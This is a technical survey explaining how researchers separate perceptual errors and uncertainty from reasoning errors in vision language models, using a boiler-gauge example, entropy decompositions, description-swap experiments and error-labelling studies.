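# Separating perceptual from inferential uncertainty in vision language models

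## How a vision language model answers, and two sources of doubt

A vision language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Developers build such models into search tools, aids for blind people, systems that interpret medical scans and robots that inspect factories. A model can answer a question about an image wrongly because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but reasoned badly about it. Similarly, it may be unsure what the image shows or unsure what follows from it. The remedies differ, since a sharper photograph helps when a dial is unreadable but not when the model's arithmetic is wrong. It is therefore useful to know which problem the model has, preferably before acting on its answer.

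### From image to answer

Suppose a user shows a vision language model a photograph of the pressure gauge on a home boiler and asks, "How much pressure do I need to add to reach the maker's recommended level?" The needle is at 0.8 bar and the maker recommends 1.5 bar, so the right answer is 0.7 bar.

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a network that divides the image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Much of the research in this field relies on Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connecting layer is a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one. The merged vectors are the image tokens, and a needle tip and the tick marks beside it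 may well end up in the same token.

From this point the model handles the image much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors are placed in the language model's context beside the vectors for the words. The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector at every position, called the hidden state, using information from other positions. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

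Vision language models do not always separate seeing from reasoning at the connecting layer. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, comes fairly close. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes its vision encoder as converting the image into a sequence of vectors and passing them on. Qwen3-VL takes features from three different depths of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, a technique known as DeepStack. IBM's Granite models also insert visual features at several layers, though in a different way, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports. Qwen3-VL's training doesn't confine seeing to the encoder either. The Qwen Team trained the connecting layer alone only in the opening stage, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more.

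Many current models also write a reasoning trace before they answer. For the boiler, a model might write that the needle points to 0.8, recall that the maker recommends 1.5, and subtract. *PDCR* (2026) annotated such traces step by step. It classed about 30% of the steps as visual perception and the rest as textual reasoning, and found that the perception steps attend strongly to the image tokens. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, write the process as two draws. The model first generates a description *p* from the image and question, then its reasoning *r* from the image, the question and *p*. The second draw's dependence on the image causes a problem later on.

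### Three ways to get the gauge wrong

Suppose the model answers 0.5 instead of 0.7. Three kinds of error could produce this answer. The model may have made a perceptual error, which means it misread, missed or invented something in the image. For example, it may have read the needle as 1.0 and subtracted correctly. Object hallucination, the reporting of an object that is not there, counts as a perceptual error whatever its cause. The model may instead have made an inferential error, reading 0.8 and using the right figure of 1.5 but subtracting incorrectly. The third possibility is a knowledge failure, in which the model lacks, or does not retrieve, a fact about something it has recognised. In this case, it may have read 0.8 and recognised the make of boiler, but supplied 1.3 as the recommended pressure.

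Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) give two real examples in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. In the first, a model placed a palace complex in Beijing. The complex was the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, but when asked whether it was, the model replied that it was the Forbidden City. In the second, a model placed the home of a moth on the east coast of North America. It recognised the Pale Tussock Moth when asked, but its answer had the wrong continent. Vo and colleagues divide this second kind of failure further by naming the subject in the question. If the answer is then right, the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. They call their labels operational because an error may not have one identifiable source.

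Gauges are a good example because they have turned out to be hard for models to see. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (FlagEval Team, late 2025) tested 18 models on photographs of measuring instruments. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct unit 96.2% of the time and the correct value 30.7% of the time. Models mistook pointer positions and confused neighbouring ticks, and letting them reason for longer barely helped, as one would expect if the errors were mostly perceptual.

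Those scores are out of date for at least some images. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's robotics model read instruments with 86% success, and 93% when it could zoom in and run code, compared with 23% for its predecessor. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) extended the testing to ten types of instrument. *InSituMeasure* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on images of gauges from real industrial monitoring, with haze, reflections, obstructions and awkward camera angles. The best model got both value and unit right only 25.7% of the time. These results are compatible because the test sets differ.

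A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model read the image correctly. If the model had misread the needle as 1.0 and misremembered the recommendation as 1.7, it would still have answered 0.7. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reasoning trace can describe the image falsely and still reach a correct answer, or describe it accurately and reach a wrong one.

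### Being wrong and being unsure

A model's uncertainty concerns how it spreads its probability over the possible answers, which may not match whether its answer is correct. Shen and colleagues sorted gauge readings by correctness and confidence, and found confident wrong readings as well as correct ones with too little confidence. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that the machine-learning literature often conflates a model's uncertainty with its accuracy.

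A model can misread 0.8 as 1.0 with no perceptual uncertainty, and then no measure of its uncertainty will catch the error. The FlagEval Team found something similar with clocks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" on 73% of the real clock photographs, which the team attributed to a language prior, meaning an answer that the model favours whatever the image shows.

Researchers use a few standard measures to compare confidence with correctness:

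- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A confidence of 0.9 in a wrong answer costs 0.81.
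- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The same measure applies to any two classes.

The three metrics measure different things. For example, a model that reports 70% confidence in everything and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE but an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers usually compute all three against the final answer alone, so none of them shows whether the model's doubt was about the image.

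### The usual division cuts the other way

Statisticians already have a famous way of dividing uncertainty in two. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard introduction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. It is tempting to match these up with the image and the reasoning. The boiler shows why that fails, since all four combinations occur:

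| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Steam on the glass hides the needle | The needle is in plain view, on a type of dial the model has rarely met |
| Inferential | The maker gives one figure for a cold boiler and another for a hot one, and the question leaves out which applies | The model has only a shaky grasp of the maker's figure |

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, motivate the older division with two pictures, one of a clearly visible but unfamiliar object and one of an object that something blocks from view. For the unfamiliar object, ask a human; for the hidden one, take a new picture. It is sound advice, but both cases are perceptual.

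Work on vision language models that uses the older terms, aleatoric and epistemic, also mixes perceptual and inferential uncertainty. *FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the vectors that represent the image and question, and epistemic uncertainty from how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The aleatoric estimate covers both vague questions and ambiguous image regions. The epistemic estimate rises whether the answers differ because the model reads the dial differently each time or because it calculates differently. *FUSE* combines the two estimates into a single score to predict whether an answer is correct, which is a reasonable goal but a different one from separating perceptual and inferential uncertainty.

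The older terms are also ambiguous. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two hypotheses, one certain of yes and the other certain of no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if the term means disagreement among hypotheses, but close to the minimum if it means how many hypotheses remain. "Reducible" is ambiguous too. The outcome of a fair die is pure chance until someone measures every physical quantity in the throw, after which no chance remains, as *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the point as a theorem, with an example in which no amount of ordinary training data reduces the uncertainty but a single observation from elsewhere removes all of it. Similarly, more training will not help with the steamed-up gauge, but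 wiping the glass and taking another photograph will. The label therefore depends on what one can do next, unlike the question of whether the doubt concerns the needle.

### Splitting the doubt about one answer

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm, and is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit when two answers each have probability 1/2. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, weighted by the first distribution, and it is zero only when the two match.

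Write *Y* for the answer and *P* for the model's reading of the image. Then

$$H(Y \mid \text{image, question}) = I(Y;P \mid \text{image, question}) + H(Y \mid P, \text{image, question})$$

The left side is the total entropy of the answer. The middle term, the perceptual part, is the mutual information between the answer and the reading, which is how much fixing the reading reduces that entropy on average. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of *Y* and *P* and the product of their marginals, as *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) sets out. The last term, the inferential part, is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed. The equation is true by definition and assumes nothing about the model.

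Now suppose the model is unsure about the needle, with 60% probability on 0.8 bar and 40% on 1.0 bar. If it reads 0.8, it answers 0.7 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 with probability 0.1. If it reads 1.0, those probabilities are reversed. The probability of answering 0.7 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the total entropy is about 0.98 bits. With the reading fixed, the answer is a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.51 bits are perceptual uncertainty.

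In another version of the story, the model is certain of 0.8 but uncertain about the maker's figure, and it answers 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4.

| | Unsure of the needle | Unsure of the maker's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Perceptual part | 0.51 | 0 |
| Inferential part | 0.47 | 0.97 |

One user needs a better photograph and the other needs the manual. Any single score computed from the answer probabilities will be almost the same in both cases. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) makes the same criticism of a single stated confidence, and trains models to state two.

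The inferential term in this equation covers doubt about facts as well as doubt about logic or arithmetic, so knowledge failures have no separate term. The perceptual term counts only the doubt about the image that affects the answer. The model's reading of the needle has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.51 carry through to the answer. If the question were instead whether the pressure is below 1.2 bar, both readings would give yes, and the perceptual term could drop to zero even though the needle would be no easier to see.

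Earlier work has used the same algebra. The closest precedent, *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), adds different clarifications to an ambiguous text question and measures how much the answers shift between them. It labels this mutual-information term aleatoric. In the standard formula that Kirchhof and colleagues discuss, the model's parameters take the place of the clarifications and the same term is called epistemic, so the meaning of the split depends entirely on what one chooses to hold fixed.

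### Why nobody can simply compute it

The main obstacle is that *P* is hidden, since no component of the model holds "the reading". Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's internal states. Vo and colleagues train two kinds of probe, a single linear layer and a small two-layer Transformer, on states taken before the answer begins. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not whether the model uses it to answer.

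The obvious substitute is the model's written description. One could sample many descriptions, hold each fixed, and see how the answers vary. This works only if the model used the written description to reach its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of that assumption on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of the image while they reason. Replacing the zoomed-in crops with crops of the wrong place hardly changed accuracy, but inserting mistakes into the text of the trace changed it a good deal. The answers therefore depended little on the crops but to some extent on the text, which leaves a little hope that written descriptions could serve as the substitute.

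Even a faithful description can hide perceptual uncertainty. Once a trace contains the sentence "the needle points to 0.8 bar", it no longer shows the 40% probability the model gave to 1.0 bar. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) argues that the probability of the final answer then increasingly reflects the model's commitment to its own trace, while the image may be as ambiguous as before. A single trace therefore cannot reveal the perceptual uncertainty, and many traces are needed.

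A model may also look at the image more than once. The robotics model that Graesser and Xu describe zooms in, marks points on the gauge, runs code to estimate proportions, and finally applies what it knows about the instrument. Its perception has no single end point. Reasoning can also guide later looks. For example, a model that has just recalled the figure of 1.5 bar may go back and check the needle against it. If one fixes only the first reading, the inferential part wrongly includes everything the model gains or loses from later looks.

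Finally, checking a model's reading of an image requires deciding what counts as correct. Wu and colleagues create their images from text, using Sudoku grids and graphs that the model must colour, so the original text is a complete description against which they can check the model's own. They also give the model that correct description and measure how well it reasons from it. They concede that such a description is hard to define for ordinary photographs.

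### A test for any claimed separation

Since no one can observe perceptual and inferential uncertainty directly, a method that claims to measure them needs evidence that its scores respond correctly to changes in the input. The perceptual score should rise when the image is degraded and the question stays the same, and the inferential score should rise when the question is harder and the image stays the same. In each case, the other score should stay roughly constant.

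Each score must also stay steady when the other source changes, because otherwise a single total-uncertainty score could pass both checks under two names. De Jong and colleagues prove the parallel point for aleatoric and epistemic scores. They then ran the full test on image classifiers and other small networks, cutting the training data to raise epistemic uncertainty and shuffling labels to raise aleatoric uncertainty. With a suitable method, each score generally followed its own source. But none of the methods tested fully separated the two, and even in the better family of methods, changing one source also changed the other's score, with a correlation of about 0.6. There is no reason to expect separation to be easier in vision language models.

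Two scores may rise and fall together across ordinary examples only because blurry images and hard questions occur together. Testing this requires varying image blur and question difficulty one at a time.

The entropy equation only partly passes this test. If the calculation in the doubtful needle example is made harder, so that each reading leads to its own answer with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the inferential part rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, as it should. But the perceptual part falls from 0.51 to 0.11 bits, although the needle is exactly as hard to read as before, because the total cannot exceed 1 bit when there are only two answers. One alternative is to measure perceptual uncertainty by the entropy of the reading, which is 0.97 bits in both cases. However, the parts then no longer add up to the total, and doubts about the image count even when they make no difference to the answer.

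The two changes also need to be chosen carefully. Asking for the boiler's pressure to two decimal places makes the question harder, but it also requires the model to read the needle more precisely, so both scores should change. The question could instead ask for the same pressure in pounds per square inch, which adds a step of arithmetic without making the needle harder to read.

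## Assigning an error to seeing or reasoning by replacing one stage

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer about the boiler. One way to find out why is to tell it that the needle points to 0.8 bar and ask again. If it now answers correctly, it had probably misread the gauge. If it is still wrong, a correct reading was not enough to fix the answer. Researchers have used this idea in two kinds of experiment. In one, they give the model a correct description of the image and test whether it can reason from that description to the answer. In the other, they give the model's own description to a language model that cannot see the image and test whether that model can answer.

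### Giving the model a correct description

Wu and colleagues ran the cleanest version of the first experiment, using two kinds of puzzle. In graph colouring, the model sees a drawing of seven to nine dots, some joined by lines, and must use as few colours as possible to colour the dots so that no line connects two of the same colour. In Sudoku, it must complete a partly filled grid of handwritten digits. The source text for each image, a list of lines or a grid of digits, serves as the correct description. Wu and colleagues had two small open models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, write a description of the puzzle and then solve it, with a marker between the two parts.

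They measured three things on 500 test puzzles of each kind:

- End-to-end accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves from the image.
- Perception accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model describes exactly right. One missing line counts as a failure.
- Counterfactual reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles that the model solves after the researchers swap its description for the correct one.

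The swap changes one term in the second of the two draws described earlier. With *x* for the image and question and π for the model, the ordinary reasoning *r* depends on the model's description *p*, and the counterfactual reasoning *r′* on the correct one, *p*\*:

$$r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, p^*)$$

Wu and colleagues reject the simpler method of checking, without a swap, whether the model's reasoning is correct given its own description. Under that method, a model could score well by producing descriptions that are easy to reason from. For example, a model that overlooks half the lines in a graph has an easier graph to colour. In Sudoku the bias can go the other way, since one misread digit may leave a grid that even perfect reasoning can't solve.

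Swapping in a correct description doesn't fully separate seeing from reasoning, because the image *x* appears in both formulas and the model can still use it while reasoning. The model might follow its own reading of the image over the correct description, or in an ordinary run it might correct an earlier misreading. Counterfactual accuracy therefore measures how well the model reasons when given both the image and a correct description, which is slightly different from how well it reasons from text alone.

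### Why averages cannot assign the blame

After standard reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B solved 18.8% of the graph-colouring puzzles. It described 22.6% of them exactly, and solved 31.0% when it had the correct description. If the model needed both a correct description and sound reasoning, and the two succeeded independently, it would have solved about 7% (0.226 × 0.310) rather than 18.8%.

The most likely reason is that the puzzles that are easier to read are also easier to solve, since a graph with few lines is easier both to copy down and to colour. If every success came from an exact description, the model solved 83% of the puzzles it had read correctly (18.8 out of 22.6), and a correct description would have let it solve only about 16% of those it had misread. Some successes may also have been luck, because a colouring worked out from a misread graph can be valid for the real one,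 especially if the model's only mistake was to add a line.

The averages don't show why the model failed any particular puzzle, but they do set a minimum for how often it had trouble with both seeing and reasoning. The model misdescribed 77.4% of the puzzles and failed 69.0% even with the correct description. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 46.4% of the puzzles must fall in both groups. On nearly half the test, then, the model misread the graph and would probably have failed even if it had read it correctly. Supplying the correct description raised accuracy by only 12.2 points.

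An evaluator therefore has to attribute errors to seeing or reasoning one puzzle at a time, preferably over several runs, since these models generate words partly at random and can fail once by chance. Vo and colleagues take the same item-by-item approach to factual questions.

### The same swap on real diagrams

Physics and geometry diagrams do not come with a source text, so people have to write the correct description. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, took problems that five models had failed with the diagram in view, and replaced the diagram with a caption written by a human. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they removed the image altogether. The models then solved the following shares of the problems they had failed:

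| Model | Physics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11% | 58% |

In geometry, a good caption corrected about half the failures for most models. In physics it corrected few, except for Gemini. The open models may well have misread the physics diagrams too, but they mostly could not solve the problems even from a good caption. A caption will therefore correct more failures in a model that reasons better, so more of that model's failures will look perceptual even if it reads diagrams no worse than other models do.

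The human captions, which are treated as correct, can also leave out something useful. On geometry, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.0% with them but 71.4% with captions it had written itself. Jaiswal and colleagues also count recognising the physical principle in a diagram as perception, though many people would call it knowledge.

They also found that models sometimes failed a problem with its diagram after solving it from the text alone. On one physics benchmark, this happened on 46.1% of the problems that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had solved from the text, and on 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Misread diagrams probably explain part of this, but a model will also sometimes fail a problem it solved before, even when nothing has changed. Repeating the text-only run would show how much of the effect is chance.

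### Why training improves reasoning more than perception

Wu and colleagues used their puzzles to study how training affects perception and reasoning. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B both started near zero. On Sudoku, fine-tuning raised counterfactual reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 44.8 points for InternVL3.5-2B, while perception accuracy rose by 9.8 and 0.2 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries puzzles and is rewarded for correct answers, also improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both tasks.

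The two kinds of training turn out to neglect perception for different reasons. In fine-tuning, the problem is length. The description made up only 2.2% of the tokens in the graph-colouring solutions and 2.5% in the Sudoku ones. The training loss, which measures how far the model is from the text it should imitate, is an average over tokens, so the description hardly affected it. Wu and colleagues replaced this loss with

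$$\lambda \frac{L_p}{|p|} + (1-\lambda)\frac{L_r}{|r|}$$

where *L* is the total loss on the description or the reasoning, the bars denote its length in tokens, and λ sets how much the description matters. With the best λ, end-to-end accuracy rose by 10.0 to 13.8 points over standard fine-tuning. A method that adjusts the balance automatically during training gained up to 18.2 points, taking InternVL3.5-2B from 0.8% to 19.0% on Sudoku. Too much weight on the description hurt reasoning, so the best results came from a moderate increase.

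The same method failed in reinforcement learning. With λ at 0.5, Qwen3-VL-2B's perception accuracy on graph colouring fell from 22.6% to 2.2%. The reward seems to be the problem, because a perfect description gets no reward if the reasoning after it is wrong. Over 2,500 attempts in each setting, the reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception.

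That comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. A single attempt contains only the model's own description, so Wu and colleagues had to score reasoning against that description, a measure they otherwise avoid. If the model misreads a Sudoku as one with no solution, the attempt counts as a reasoning failure and also loses the reward, which strengthens the apparent link between reasoning and reward.

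Still, adding a reward for correct descriptions mostly helped. Qwen3-VL-2B gained 3.6 points on graph colouring and 6.0 on Sudoku. InternVL3.5-2B gained 2.0 on graph colouring and lost 1.6 on Sudoku. When the researchers repeated one Sudoku run five times, the results had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the smaller changes could be noise. On three benchmarks of ordinary images, Qwen3-VL-2B gained between zero and 3.3 points from the corrections to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

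### Giving the model's description to a reasoner that cannot see

Wu and colleagues could reward correct descriptions because they already had them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, found a substitute for ordinary images, where nobody has written down the correct description. They check whether the model's own description contains enough to answer the question. Their training method, MoCA, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and goes through these steps:

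1. The model alternates between blocks of text that record what it sees and blocks that reason about it, and then gives its answer.
2. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-14B, receives the question and the blocks about the image, but neither the image nor the reasoning.
3. If the text-only model reaches the correct answer, the description earns a perception reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. The vision language model's own answer earns a separate outcome reward if it is correct.

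The total reward is the outcome reward plus 0.3 times the perception reward. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the average of the eight. Training then makes the text in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Ordinarily every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a good description suffers whenever the arithmetic after it goes wrong. MoCA adjusts the advantage of the description's tokens in failed attempts, depending on how the text-only model did:

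| Model's answer | Text-only model's answer | Interpretation | Treatment of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Good seeing and good thinking | Both rewards |
| Right | Wrong | The description looks insufficient, but the model succeeded anyway | Outcome reward only |
| Wrong | Right | Bad thinking | Penalty shrinks by 20% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Bad seeing | Penalty grows by 20% |

For example, if a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.5, its reasoning tokens keep that value. Its description tokens get −0.4 if the text-only model could use the description and −0.6 if it could not.

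The "bad seeing" verdict is the least reliable. When both models fail, the description was probably inadequate, but nobody has tested whether the vision language model would have reasoned correctly from a better one. Many of the graph-colouring failures above, in which Qwen3-VL-2B misread the graph and could not have coloured it correctly anyway, would fall in this row.

A description can also pass the test without being much good. The text-only model may answer correctly from the question alone. In Jaiswal and colleagues' study, the five models solved 16% to 36% of the physics problems with no diagram or caption. Running the text-only model once without the description would show how often this happens. The description may also contain the answer. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the question asks which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides, and the model's description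 states that the AWS logo does not appear, so the text-only model has nothing left to work out.

Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge whether each of 979 descriptions held enough information to deduce the correct answer. The text-only model's verdicts matched the majority judgment 86.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

People judged only 7% of the 594 descriptions that the text-only model passed to be insufficient, but they judged 23% of the 385 that it failed to be sufficient. That 23% may have been failures of the text-only model's reasoning rather than failures of seeing. Wang and colleagues argue that the reduced penalty makes training robust to such mistakes. But the penalty is reduced only when the text-only model succeeds, so a good description that it fails to use doesn't get the reduction. The annotators didn't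 see the images either, so they judged whether a description was sufficient, not whether it was true.

Wu and colleagues provide a more direct check because the truth is known in their puzzles. They tried a similar reward in which the small model had to answer from its own description without the image. With one attempt per description, the reward correlated only 0.32 to 0.47 with whether the description was correct. Averaging over four attempts raised the correlation to between 0.66 and 0.71. A single attempt without the image is therefore a noisy test of perception, at least when the reasoner is weak.

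As a training method, MoCA worked well. The table shows accuracy on five benchmarks for the original model, for training on the outcome reward alone, for training on both rewards without the adjusted penalties, and for the full method:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Outcome reward only | Both rewards | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (small details in large images) | 71.4 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
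| InfoVQA (infographics) | 80.7 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| SlideVQA (slide decks) | 38.9 | 54.1 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 54.3 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 68.2 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 73.8 |

The perception reward and the adjusted penalties both helped on the tasks that depend most on seeing and made almost no difference on MMMU and MathVista, as one would expect if the perception reward targets perception. Asking the untrained model to separate seeing from reasoning made it worse, with accuracy on V\* falling from 71.4% to 68.3%. An experiment that imposes this format may therefore cause some of the errors it is meant to diagnose.

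### Sorting the steps of a trace

*PDCR* avoids the need for a separate description. It leaves the reasoning trace as it is and asks how much each step depends on the image. For step *h*, with the question *q* and the earlier steps held fixed, it calculates

$$V = \log \pi(h \mid \text{image}, q, \text{earlier steps}) - \log \pi(h \mid \text{blank image}, q, \text{earlier steps})$$

In the boiler example, the step "the needle points to 0.8 bar" becomes much less probable when a white rectangle replaces the image, so its score is high. The step "1.5 minus 0.8 is 0.7" is about equally probable with either image, so its score is close to zero. An algorithm picks the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible, and labels the high-scoring steps as perception and the low-scoring steps as reasoning.

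To check the method, *PDCR* had GPT-5 label the steps in 10,000 traces from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a sample of 100 steps, GPT-5's labels had a kappa of 0.79 with the consensus of two human experts, who had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, so people and models can evidently agree on which steps involve looking. The automatic split was less reliable. It matched GPT-5's labels about 76% of the time, compared with about 69% for calling every step reasoning. Blurring the image or covering it with noise worked as well as blanking it. Rotating it by 90 degrees lowered accuracy to 65.9%, presumably because the model could still read most of what it needed.

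*PDCR* uses the split in training, where it rewards each step by how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. It compares perception steps only with other perception steps, so that the more numerous reasoning steps do not set the scale for their rewards. The benefit was small, with Qwen3-VL-8B averaging 59.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 58.5% when all steps shared one scale and 58.3% when the model was rewarded only for its final output.

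*PDCR*'s score also can't show by itself whether an error came from seeing or reasoning. A misreading such as "The needle points to 1.0 bar" may depend on the image as much as the correct reading does. A high score identifies a step that depends on the image, but someone still has to check whether the model read the image correctly.

### Asking a judge to label the error

The cheapest way to assign blame is to show a judge the image, the correct answer and the model's reasoning trace, and ask what went wrong. The judge is usually another AI model. The results vary enormously:

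| Source | Model that made the errors | Material | Share labelled perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Three visual mathematics datasets | 86.9% |
| Tian and colleagues | Vision-R1-7B | Mathematics, logic and general visual questions | 55.2% |
| *MMArch* | Several models pooled | Questions about architecture | 20.3% |

*From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5, which classified another 33.1% of the errors as logic errors. In *MMArch* (2026), the largest category, more than a third of the failures, was incorrectly combining the evidence with the relevant principle.

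Much of this variation is probably real, since the models and questions differ, but some of it comes from how researchers define the categories. *BEAR-Bench* (2026) sorted the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro into five types: location, counting, reading text or visual attributes, reading values off charts, and meaning or reasoning. The first four involve looking at the image, though counting could reasonably be classed as either seeing or reasoning.

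Changes in these shares are also easy to misread. *ThinkWise* (2026) labelled 200 errors per model before and after a new kind of training. The share of perceptual errors fell by 8.4 points, while the shares of reasoning and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5. The model had not become worse at arithmetic, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so a drop in perceptual errors raises the shares of the other types. For example, if a model makes 60 perceptual errors and 40 reasoning errors, and training removes 30 of the perceptual ones, reasoning errors go from 40% to 57% of the total, although there are still 40 of them. Reporting errors per hundred questions would avoid this confusion.

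The judges' reliability is a separate problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues checked 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts by hand and agreed with 33. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 68% to 91%. They also used the judge to compare training methods, and it found perceptual errors in 805 of 3,044 answers after ordinary training and in 781 after training with their own method. That difference of 24 answers is very small given that the judge may be wrong about one verdict in six.

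Other checks give similar results. Jaiswal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 between GPT-4V and people on perceptual errors. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), human experts, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the same 50 errors. Kappa was at least 0.57, and all three gave the same label 68.2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were about whether a model had misunderstood a concept (a knowledge failure) or reasoned badly with it (an inferential error).

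Agreement with people is only indirect evidence, because people can be wrong too. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, therefore built a test where the right label is known. They had GPT-5 insert exactly one error of perception, knowledge, reasoning or question understanding into each of several thousand sound reasoning traces. Human reviewers then removed every case that could plausibly belong to more than one category. This and other quality checks left 1,997 traces.

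The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, identified the type of error correctly 66.7% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 64.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Newer models may well do better, but these cases were easier than real traces because each had only one error and no ambiguity. The share of errors that a judge model attributes to seeing or reasoning is therefore best treated as a rough estimate, especially if the judge is smaller than these models.

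### Errors with two causes

Most labelling schemes require one label per error, so they need a rule for cases where a model both misreads the image and reasons badly. *Seeing with You* (2026) instructs the judge to choose perception if the misreading caused the later mistakes, "even if reasoning also fails". This rule is sensible, but it counts those mixed cases as perceptual errors. *BEAR-Bench* instead allows several labels per error.

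Tian and colleagues considered failures with more than one type of error too rare to matter, having found fewer than 20 in a human audit of 500 failures. This seems to conflict with the graph-colouring results, where for at least 46.4% of the puzzles the model both gave a wrong description and failed when given a correct one. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they also counted different things. A judge who reads a trace can see only the mistakes that the model made. If a model misreads a graph and then colours the misread graph correctly, the judge finds only a perceptual error. Only replacing the model's description with a correct one can show that the model would also have failed on the right graph.

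Jaiswal and colleagues found that about 40% of perceptual errors in physics came with a calculation error, whether the model had misdescribed the scene, misexplained it or misread a value. In geometry, about 49% came with a misapplied concept, regardless of what the model had misperceived. They conclude that perceptual errors spread indiscriminately into the reasoning. But the models may just be prone to calculation errors in physics and to misapplying concepts in geometry, and might have made many of these mistakes even if they had perceived everything correctly.

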